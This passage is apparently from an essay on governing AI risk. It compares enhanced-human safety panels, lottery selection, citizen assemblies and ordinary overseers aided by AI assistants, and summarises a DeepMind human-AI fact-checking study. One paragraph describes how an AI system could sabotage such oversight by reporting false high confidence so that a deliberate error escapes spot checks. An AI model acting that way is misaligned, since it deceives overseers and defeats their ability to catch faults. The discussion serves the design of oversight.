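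If the panel had to publish its reasons, journalists and research institutes could explain them to everyone else, and if access to enhancement were open, some of those journalists and researchers would be enhanced themselves. But companies could study the reasons to learn which faults the panel tends to miss, and an AI system trained on the published reports could learn this too. The panel could keep its tests secret for a few years and still safely publish its risk estimates, votes and dissenting members' arguments.

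### Choosing the members

An election would give the members a mandate they could not get from an examination, but it might also keep out the people the panel was designed for. Jefferson and colleagues cite a 1969 survey of leadership research as evidence that voters may be put off by candidates more than about 20 IQ points above them. If so, an electorate with an average IQ of 100 would hesitate over anyone above 120, and candidates would have a motive to hide their abilities. The evidence is old, and voters don't see candidates' IQ scores. But a candidate who could not explain a correct safety argument simply would still be at a disadvantage.

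A lottery would remove the advantage that good campaigners have in an election. Organisers could draw the 50 members at random from the enhanced adults who passed a test of their ability to find faults in AI systems. This would stop a government or company from filling the panel with its friends. The members would still not be typical of humanity, because people who accept enhancement and want to oversee AI are unusual.

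Lotteries are better suited to the body that makes the final decision, since its members need no special ability and could come from the whole population. In 2016 Ireland asked 99 randomly selected citizens to study its abortion law, among other subjects. They heard from experts and made recommendations, and the public voted on changing the law in a 2018 referendum. A larger group also represents minorities better. The chance of leaving out a minority that makes up 2% of the population falls from 36% for a group of 50 to under 2% for a group of 200.

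Enhanced and unenhanced people could also serve on the same panel. The unenhanced members could ask for explanations on the spot and tell the public if they did not get them. Mill's rule that the educated must never be able to outvote everyone else suggests giving the unenhanced members most of the seats, say 30 out of 50. Even then, if the 20 enhanced members voted together, they would need only six of the others to win. Requiring a majority of each group would protect both but make deadlock more likely. Neither rule would prevent unenhanced members from deferring to colleagues who argue better than they do.

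Members could also come from many countries, with a limit on the number from each. If governments appointed them by treaty, the limit would make it harder for a single country to control the panel. But a mix of nationalities wouldn't make enhanced members think more like unenhanced people. An enhanced Brazilian and an enhanced Korean might have more in common with each other than with their neighbours.

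### Ordinary people with AI assistants

All these designs are meant to make enhanced people safe to trust. A government could avoid the problem by keeping ordinary overseers and giving them AI assistants. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a version of this at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Complementarity means that people and AI do better together than either does alone. This is hard to achieve because people working with an AI often do worse than the AI alone.

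The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as a measure of the AI's confidence. They also recruited people online to check the sentences, and compared all the answers with those of high-quality human raters.

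The AI was more accurate than the people overall, but less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It got 60.5% of those right, while a majority vote of the people got 71.3% right. The researchers therefore used the people's answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% |
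| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 hardest sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with the AI's evidence shown to the people | 91.3% |

The best arrangement made about 29% fewer mistakes than the AI alone. Some of the final gain may have come from practice, since people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

The researchers also varied what the assistant showed people. When people saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict, they did very well if the AI was right, but worse than unaided people if it was wrong. Only one of the nine forms of help improved accuracy overall. It showed people the search results and selected quotations and left them to draw their own conclusions. With this help, people were right 79.3% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and did no worse when it was wrong. A form of debate, with one argument for each answer,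 made no difference, perhaps because there was too much to read.

These benefits disappeared as people gained experience. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence stopped helping them. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than they were alone. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, but the researchers conclude that the best way to help people will keep changing as both people and AI improve.

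For AI oversight, this approach has large advantages over enhancement. It is available now, nobody needs surgery, and governments can choose the overseers from the whole population. Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition the authority on what people value. That is a strong argument for letting ordinary people decide how much risk a new medicine is worth, because neither an AI nor an enhanced panel could be better informed about this than the people whose values are at stake. Even if a good enough AI could predict what a committee would decide, the committee would still need to make the decision, because correctly predicting that people would agree to something does not mean they have agreed to it.

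On questions of fact, the approach moves much of the problem to the AI. In the best arrangement, the AI's verdict stood unless its confidence was low, so people's answers were used for only 15% of the sentences. This is sensible if the AI's confidence is a reliable guide to its accuracy, as it largely was. But a system could hide a fault by reporting high confidence, and its verdict would stand. The overseers could check a random 5% of the confident answers, but a single deliberate error would still have a 95% chance of escaping them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that future systems might sabotage the process in this way, and give this as a reason to keep people involved.

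People can test an AI assistant more thoroughly than an enhanced person, because they can run it on thousands of cases. They can also replace it without wronging anyone, and compare assistants from rival companies. But testing requires cases where people already know the right answer. The researchers expect these to become scarce as AI overtakes the experts who supply the answers, and say there may already be none for some moral questions. Enhanced people could help here by checking the assistants, without holding any power over the final decision.

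### The panel under new rules

The most promising combination is to let enhanced people estimate the risk and ordinary people decide whether to accept it. Suppose enhancement is open to everyone, and the panel's 50 members are chosen by lottery from people in many countries who pass the tests. They serve for ten years and publish their reasons. An assembly of 200 people, drawn at random from all the countries taking part, works alongside the panel. It excludes nobody, but most of its members will be unenhanced as long as most people are. The assembly has AI assistants from several companies, decides how much risk is acceptable, and has the last word. Suppose it has set the limit at 1%, and a company then asks to train a system that is expected to find treatments for several common diseases.

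In the advising version, the panel still estimates a 2% chance of escape. The assembly's members first write down their own view of the company's plan, then study the panel's evidence, and see its estimate and recommendation last. This procedure borrows from the DeepMind experiments, although evidence about an AI system's future behaviour is harder to judge than a quotation from a website. If the assembly follows the panel, it is applying a limit that it set itself. If it wants the medicines enough to accept a 2% chance, it has to raise the limit publicly, for every company. Some members will still defer to the panel because they feel out of their depth.

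Instead of vetoing the project, the panel can halt it for 90 days. During that time the company can challenge the estimate, enhanced scientists outside the panel can check it, and patients can speak to the assembly. The halt then ends unless the assembly votes to extend it, and the panel cannot impose another without new evidence. A patient who loses a possible treatment will know that a randomly chosen assembly, which could have included them, made the decision. In return, everyone accepts the risk that the assembly will overrule the panel when the panel is right.

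The commanding version changes most, because the panel loses the power to start anything, and so to command. The assembly decides whether to train the system and which diseases come first. The panel may supervise the training and write the system's technical instructions, but other officials control the computers and can switch them off, and the panel cannot give orders to any AI system used by the police or army. Its members' job becomes something like a chief engineer's. The drawback would be greatest in an emergency that only another AI system could stop. The panel might know within an hour which system to launch, but would have to wait for 200 people to agree.
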